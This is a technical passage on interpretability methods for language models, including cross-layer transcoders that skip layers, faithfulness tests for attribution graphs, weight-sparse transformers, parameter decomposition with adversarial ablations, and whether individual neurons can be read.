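A reader learns little more from seven features with the same meaning than from one, which is one reason to prefer the shorter graph. Ameisen and colleagues add that long chains are fragile, since a chain can't be traced past a step whose feature is missing from the dictionary. If each step has a 90% chance of having a usable feature, a chain of seven can be traced in full only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the time.

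The objection to it is that the CLT's causal structure differs from that of the original model, in which each MLP writes only at its own layer. The difference may be harmless for the Copenhagen features alone, because each step only strengthens the same signal. But Denmark is a different concept, and it is also the answer. If Denmark features in one layer help activate Copenhagen features in the next, and these then support Denmark, a graph that jumps from layer 1 to the output omits part of how the model reaches its answer.

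The single-layer graph isn't conclusive, because single-layer transcoders are also approximations and could contain steps that the model lacks. A direct test would block what the Denmark features pass to later Copenhagen features, leave everything else unchanged and measure how far the score for "Denmark" falls.

### When a CLT skips a layer

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that this kind of shortcut is a general bias. It began as a one-week project posted on LessWrong, and ICML, a machine learning conference, lists a paper of the same name for 2026. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

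(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*),

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences. For example, ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1) equals 1 if *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, and 0 otherwise. A neuron in the second layer adds up the four results and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It learned eight first-layer features that work as a lookup table. Four of them recognise the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and write the final answer straight into the second layer's output. Single-layer transcoders, which can't write to a later layer's output, learned the actual two-step calculation.

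Removing the second-layer neuron stops the original network from producing the answer, yet the CLT's graph has no feature at that point. This error occurs even though the CLT matches the network after every layer, so Olah's comparison with sorting programs doesn't rule it out.

The researchers attribute the bias to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's writing directions. If a feature writes to nine layers with a direction of length 1 in each, the concatenated vector has length √9 = 3. Nine separate features, each writing to one layer with a direction of length 1, would have a total length of 9. So once an early feature is active, using it to write to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

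In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained single-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers, whereas the contribution from single-layer transcoders built up steadily with depth. These patterns fit the argument that a CLT can be unfaithful to the model, but they don't prove it. A CLT is meant to move repeated signals into early features, so even a faithful one would lean towards the early layers to some extent.

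A case from Gemma comes closer to showing a missing step. Given the MIT software licence up to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Single-layer transcoders give one group of features for forms of "sell" and another for lists of present-tense verbs. The list features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had similar effects on an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised.

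The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT. Its graph mostly connects "sell" to features in the first two layers that identify tokens or are active on almost any text, which suggests pure memorisation. The single-layer graph suggests general grammar plus a correction for this licence. The experiments on new text support the claim that Gemma uses something like the verb features, but they don't support every detail of the single-layer graph. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT's graph could be accurate for the licence, and that some of the intermediate structure in the single-layer graph could be an artefact of the transcoders.

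Readers on LessWrong raised two main objections. One asked for inputs on which the CLT and the hand-built network give different answers, because this reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reply was that two methods can give the same answer on every input and still work differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Another reader thought the licence case might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers replied that they see such omissions as a consequence of the penalty and were working on more cases.

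The researchers think the most promising fix is a penalty that adds up the lengths of a feature's writing directions layer by layer, so that writing to nine layers would count as 9 instead of 3. A reader who tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Another proposal limits each feature to writing to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. The researchers had not tested either change themselves.

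### Tests across many features

Individual cases can't show how often graphs mislead. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran three broader tests.

In the first test, they removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the original model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence in the graph, which counts all paths to the output, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did. Both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

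The second test covered pairs of features, again on 20 prompts. The researchers removed each feature in a graph and recorded the proportional change in the features after it. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.72.

This is good evidence that the graphs rank effects in roughly the right order. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effects and no evidence about their direction, because the researchers ignored signs. Each time they removed a feature, they also fixed the MLP outputs in that feature's layer and the next two at values calculated in advance, a range of layers they describe as arbitrary.

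The third test compared the local replacement model with the 18-layer original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token position in both models and subtracted the unchanged run, which left one vector per layer for the effect in each model. One layer after the change, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The two figures fit together. If both vectors have length 1, their squared difference is

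1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4,

so at this stage the models seem to disagree more about the direction of the effect than about its size.

The errors compound from layer to layer. Directions diverge gradually, but sizes can become badly wrong, and larger dictionaries do worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the normalisation factors are the cause, because the original model recalculates them after a change and the local replacement model keeps them fixed. Most of the paths they describe cross many layers, but they conclude that the graphs predict effects reasonably well only a few layers ahead and much worse over longer distances.

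Single-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs on direction. Their normalised error was lower one layer after the change but grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. This is little evidence that CLTs are much less faithful overall, but the test could easily miss a skipped step. Suppose the original model computes A → B → C and the CLT has A → B and A → C. Changing A alters C in both models, so they appear to agree. Only changing B by itself would expose the difference. The researchers also added random directions to the residual stream, which could disturb B, but they consider changes to existing features the most realistic of their tests.

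Graph scores are also a weak guide to whether a CLT still fits the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a model and kept the CLT trained before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06, because error nodes accounted for what the old features no longer captured.

### How much a successful intervention confirms

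When researchers suppress a feature in the original model and the answer changes as the graph predicts, they learn more than they could from matching outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the effect comes from the original model, even though the features belong to the transcoder. How strongly the result supports the graph depends on what the researchers changed, where they changed it and what they held fixed.

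Interventions usually change whole supernodes, but features that look alike can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two CLT features that are both active on "What is the color of grass?" and seem to represent green. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other did nothing. The second feature connects mainly to features for colour codes, and inhibiting it on a question about the code for green changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

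If a researcher had put both features in a "green" supernode and suppressed them together, the answer would probably have changed, and the test would have seemed to confirm that both mattered. Looking at what a feature connects to helps only a little to prevent this mistake. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten sets of three to five similar features and asked it to rank the features in each set. Only one feature per set affected the answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ordering would score 0.5 on average. Opus scored 0.457 when it had only the texts on which each feature was most active, and 0.381 when it also had the feature's strongest later connections.

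The choice of layers can make an effect look larger. Suppose researchers suppress a feature over five different ranges of layers and the probability of the answer falls by 2, 1, 3, 12 and 4 percentage points. The largest drop is 12 points, but the average is 4.4. Researchers still have a sound reason not to pick a range at random, because holding MLP outputs fixed past the next feature in a chain blocks the effect they want to measure. A stricter test is to predict in advance how the effect will change with the range. For the acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13, where the features they act through begin, and then to shrink as the range extended further. Predictions from a graph with the wrong intermediate steps would be less likely to match both the leveling off and the decline.

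To change an answer, researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values or activate new ones well beyond their usual range. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so larger changes are needed to make up for the missing part. Changing an answer this way shows that a direction can control it, but not that the direction's normal activation accounts for it.

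Freezing the attention patterns limits what any of these tests can find. With the patterns fixed, suppressing a feature can't make the model stop attending to a relevant word or lead another head to compensate. The graph leaves out the same responses, so the test results can match it even where those responses matter. Comparing the local replacement model with the original has the same limit, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in both.

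## Tracing with the model's own weights and neurons

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output with a different calculation, and a CLT can skip a step that the model takes. Some researchers avoid both risks by tracing the model's own weights or neurons, but they must find units in the original model that are simple enough to interpret.

### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can follow one at a time.

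The models have a design like GPT-2's and were trained on Python code. Training starts with all the weights in use. After each step, the researchers keep only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the share they keep. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a deleted connection can return if it becomes useful. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

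To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a single coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every node to find the smallest set of nodes that still does the task well. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training data.

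In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The entire circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the earliest MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark. A "quote type" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. The head copies the quote type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

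This explains both where the head attends and what it copies. The two neurons and two attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. This can fail in longer texts, where the same number of brackets gives a lower average. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2. But in a text of 20 tokens, the nested list also gives 0.1, so the model should close it with only one bracket.

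Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of error from the circuit, and the real model makes both. It fails on long nested lists, as do dense models of similar ability, and an unmatched bracket in a code comment can make it close a flat list with two brackets. These successful predictions are better evidence for the circuit than accuracy on the original task.

### The cost of sparse weights

Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's few nodes severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

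Some circuits are less tidy than the one for quotation marks. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. Their description of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

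A sparse model also doesn't explain a dense model that already exists. The researchers began to address this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. Changing the quote type in the sparse model and carrying the change across a bridge made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The sparse model is a trained stand-in for the dense one here, so we again have to ask whether it works like the original.

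Jacob Drori, who developed the sparsely connected transcoders, has found that even in a sparse model, these circuits can be small yet unfaithful to the model. The search for a circuit can select any set of nodes that does the task, even if those nodes work differently when the rest of the model is running. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

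### Splitting weight matrices into components

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey split a model's weights into simpler parts without changing the model. They published it through Goodfire, which sells interpretability work and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are readable. According to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, and the company planned to spend part of its new funding on the next version of its product.

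The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each *uv*ᵀ is a rank-one matrix, here called a component. It takes the dot product of its input with *v* and outputs *u* scaled by the result. Like a transcoder feature, it has one read direction and one write direction, but it has no activation function of its own. The model's neurons still apply the nonlinearity. Δ is whatever the components leave out, so the components and Δ always add up to the original matrix.

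Only some components matter on any given token. A separate network estimates each component's causal importance, a number *g* between 0 and 1. During training, the component may run at any strength from *g* to 1, and the model's output should stay nearly the same. A component with an importance of 1 must therefore run at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 may run at any strength, including none. A penalty on *g* encourages the network to mark only the components it needs as important.

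### Why the ablations are adversarial

It isn't enough to switch off all the unimportant components together, because their effects can cancel out. For example, if 50 components each add 0.1 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.1, switching off all 100 leaves the output unchanged.

| Strength of the 100 components | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| All at zero | 0 |
| Each at a random strength | typically about 0.3 |
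| The 50 positive ones at zero, the rest at full strength | −5 |

Switching off all 100 at once leaves the output unchanged, so with that test we would wrongly conclude that every one of them is unimportant. Choosing the strengths at random works little better, because most of the changes still cancel. Braun and colleagues therefore use gradients to search for the combination of strengths that changes the model's output most, and they train the decomposition so that even this combination has little effect.

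This also discourages the kind of memorisation Olah found in a transcoder. A decomposition could in principle have one component for each training example and mark only that one as important. But the other components could then be left at full strength, and their combined output would ruin the prediction.

The protection weakens as the adversarial search gets longer. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the original's, rises from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320. Braun and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't know how much is enough. They don't think it should be complete, because a strong enough adversary can exploit interference between weights that the model isn't using.

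### Comparison with transcoders

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 components in use across the model's attention and MLP matrices. On average, 205 of these components were important on any one token.

Scaling each component by its causal importance raised the original model's loss from 2.71 to 2.99, which the original model had reached after about 9% of its training. The small set of important components therefore falls well short of reproducing the model's full ability.

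To compare their components with transcoders, the researchers replaced the outputs of all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active units, the components raised the loss by less than single-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, under each of three ways of counting units. However, the researchers had trained the components to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output, which favours the components in a test of final loss. With matched objectives, the components no longer did better in every comparison, though they held up better than transcoders on objectives they hadn't been trained for.

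The components were about as easy to interpret as features from ordinary transcoders. They also showed no sign of feature splitting. When the researchers allowed up to four times as many components, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas larger transcoders kept adding narrower features.

### Attention components that span heads

The method treats the weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix, so a single component can span several heads. Most query and key components have weight in every head. Braun and colleagues examined one early attention layer to see whether computations are really spread across its heads.

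One query component and one key component there matter on nearly every token. Together they raise the attention scores of recent tokens, most strongly in one head but also in others. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query components had little effect. Labelling the strongest head the "previous token head" would overlook the contribution of the others.

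The same query component also pairs with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair draws attention back to the last boundary, and some heads attend much further back than others. The researchers calculate each pair's strength separately for each distance between the two tokens, so their account includes the positional information that Kamath and colleagues left out of their explanation of "Aunt Sally".

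A third pair combines a query component for verbs such as "is" and "seems" with a key component for "it". The pair detects phrases such as "it is", but not very precisely, because a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### The princess lost her crown

After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues drew an attribution graph for this prediction, using gradients to estimate the direct effect of each component on the next.

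The graph has two main pathways. One starts at "princess", passes through components in the first MLP that respond to women's names and related words, and carries the gender to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The attention comes from components that are active almost everywhere, so the model copies the gender as part of its general attention to the previous token. Removing the last component in this pathway from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The other pathway starts at "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that can follow a verb.

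The researchers made two pruned versions of the graph. The first had to withstand adversarial changes to the components outside it. The second only had to predict "her" when each component ran at its estimated importance.

| | Withstands adversarial changes | No adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the graph | 150 | 6 |
| Probability of "her", components at their importance | 1.000 | 0.895 |
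| Probability of "her", random strengths | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Probability of "her", adversarial strengths | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six components cover the two pathways almost exactly and also give the right answer for "The lady lost", but they are not the whole mechanism. As the adversarial test shows, they make "her" more likely than the full model does, partly because they leave out the components that support other words. The larger graph is also incomplete, and Braun and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 of its components.

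The prompt "The prince lost" gave a graph with 160 components, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess graph. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six main components for "his", the model still predicted "his". This suggests the model predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

The adversarial test can be checked directly on a graph for a different prompt. After "< u , v", the model closes the bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention components from the original model lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same group from the graph gives 0.021 under adversarial strengths, but almost 1 when each component's strength is set to its importance. In this case, only the adversarial test predicted the original model's behaviour, and the looser test was badly wrong. Braun and colleagues expect the same problem in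 most studies that find circuits by looking for a small set of units sufficient for a task.

These graphs have the same limits as other gradient-based circuits, and nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone.

### Editing one component

Because the components are parts of the real weights, a researcher can edit them directly. Braun and colleagues chose an MLP component that was important on the opening characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction with the direction for the token "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face.

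The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. As a baseline, the researchers trained LoRA adapters, small additions to a weight matrix that are a standard way to fine-tune a model. An adapter trained on ten examples did less damage than the manual edit to the text around the emoticons but more damage elsewhere. One trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures.

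The researchers call the example cherry-picked because the model seemed to have a few components used only for emoticons. The example shows that someone can use a component's label to deliberately change a behaviour, but for now ordinary training does this better when there are enough examples to train on.

### Sparse factors without a trained replacement

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, combine the sparse connections of OpenAI's models with the ability to work on an existing model. They approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices:

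*W* ≈ *AB*.

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form one unit, which reads a few coordinates of the input and writes to a few coordinates of the output. In a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an ordinary rank-one component can have 2,000 connections, whereas a unit that reads 20 coordinates and writes to 20 has 40.

The fitting procedure needs no separate network. It uses a small sample of the model's activations to be most accurate on inputs the model receives, and a variant uses only the weights. When Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time, they matched the accuracy of transcoders while using less than 1% of the data. At equal accuracy, their circuits usually needed fewer connections. They tested several models, up to Qwen3.5-27B.

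The comparison with Goodfire's method is less direct. The original method did not reach the accuracy the test required on a single matrix, so Yan and colleagues compared circuits with a version trained with a different objective. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, they also had to fine-tune the nonzero values to stop errors from building up. Their main circuit tests fix the unselected units at their average values, so the circuits could be misleading in the way Braun and colleagues found.

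### Neurons against transcoders

The simplest units are the MLP's own neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. But when Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons in 2025, keeping only the most active neurons on each token, the transcoders were better at both reconstruction and replacement.

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated this comparison on Gemma 3 4B in October 2026 and at first got the same result. They then trained a single matrix to correct the output of the thresholded neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the neurons still reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately. Adding more trained terms improved the reconstruction but not the predictions.

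The two measures can disagree. Suppose, for example, that an MLP's output has two coordinates and later layers use only the first. One method gets the first coordinate exactly right and the second wrong by 3, for a squared error of 9. Another gets both wrong by 1, for a squared error of 2. The second method reconstructs the output better, but only the first leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that transcoders devote some of their capacity to details that barely affect the predictions.

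Their result qualifies the 2025 finding without overturning it. The neurons won on one measure, and only with a trained correction.

### Neurons in disguise

Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units when they identify the transcoder features that closely match neurons. In modern MLPs, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each side, or pole, acts separately.

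They also tested whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input the way the MLP does, by comparing the two Jacobians. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a transcoder for one layer of Gemma scored only about 0.3. Almost all of this agreement came from the features that match neurons, which scored about the same by themselves, while all the other features together scored only 0.05.

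Larger transcoders did not have many more stable features. Of the million features in the largest one, only about 22,000 reappeared when the researchers retrained it from a different starting point, and about half of the features that reappeared matched neurons. The layer itself has 20,480 poles.

Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons. Removing what the features contribute lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

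Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found a transcoder feature that was most active on that phrase, but they found almost no such neurons. Neurons also become harder to interpret when their weaker activations are included, and neuron attribution graphs of practical size had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google's public transcoders. The study covers mainly single-layer transcoders, so its results may not apply to CLTs. In two CLTs, the features that relied most on writing to later layers resembled neurons least, which is weak evidence that those connections are not the model's own.

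### How many neurons have one job

A circuit of neurons is of little use if nobody can say what the neurons do. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), that most neurons are readable. He estimates from a preliminary audit that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

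He argues that many neurons only seem to mix unrelated meanings. During training, a neuron can spread from one meaning to a related one, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". The result looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the steps in between. If he is right, superposition is a much smaller obstacle to tracing than most researchers have assumed.

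Cammarata himself says the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how far the audit goes into weak activations. Counting each pole of a neuron separately also raises the figure, since a neuron with unrelated jobs on its two sides can then count as two units with one job each.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure is not directly comparable with the later figure of 90%. A fairer comparison uses the same model both times. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Since the model has not changed, the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

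Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he does not think the work significantly changes the overall picture. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries about completeness. Even a neuron with a clear main meaning could do something quite different in combination with another, and it would be hard to guarantee that nobody had missed such a case.

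### Predicting what a neuron does

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study also from Goodfire, measured single neurons instead of relying on impressions of them. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks on each token.

They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks on each run, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss were 2 nats, it would rise by 0.058 nats, which would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average. So although each weak activation matters little, their combined effect isn't negligible.

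The researchers then grouped each neuron's activations by the role it played in the circuit, meaning which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Grouping by role suits tracing better than listing the texts that activate a neuron, because two texts that look unrelated can involve the same computation. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

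Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model that had only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that a simulation could recover.
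- The descriptions made it possible to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else, so a vague description such as "medical text" could pass it even if the neuron responds only to dosages. The simulation is a harder test because it must predict the activation strength correctly on each token. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a simulation could recover at most 0.008 of this, 73% would mean that the descriptions recover about 0.006. The result covers only strong activations, which have most of the influence on later neurons but are also the easiest to describe.
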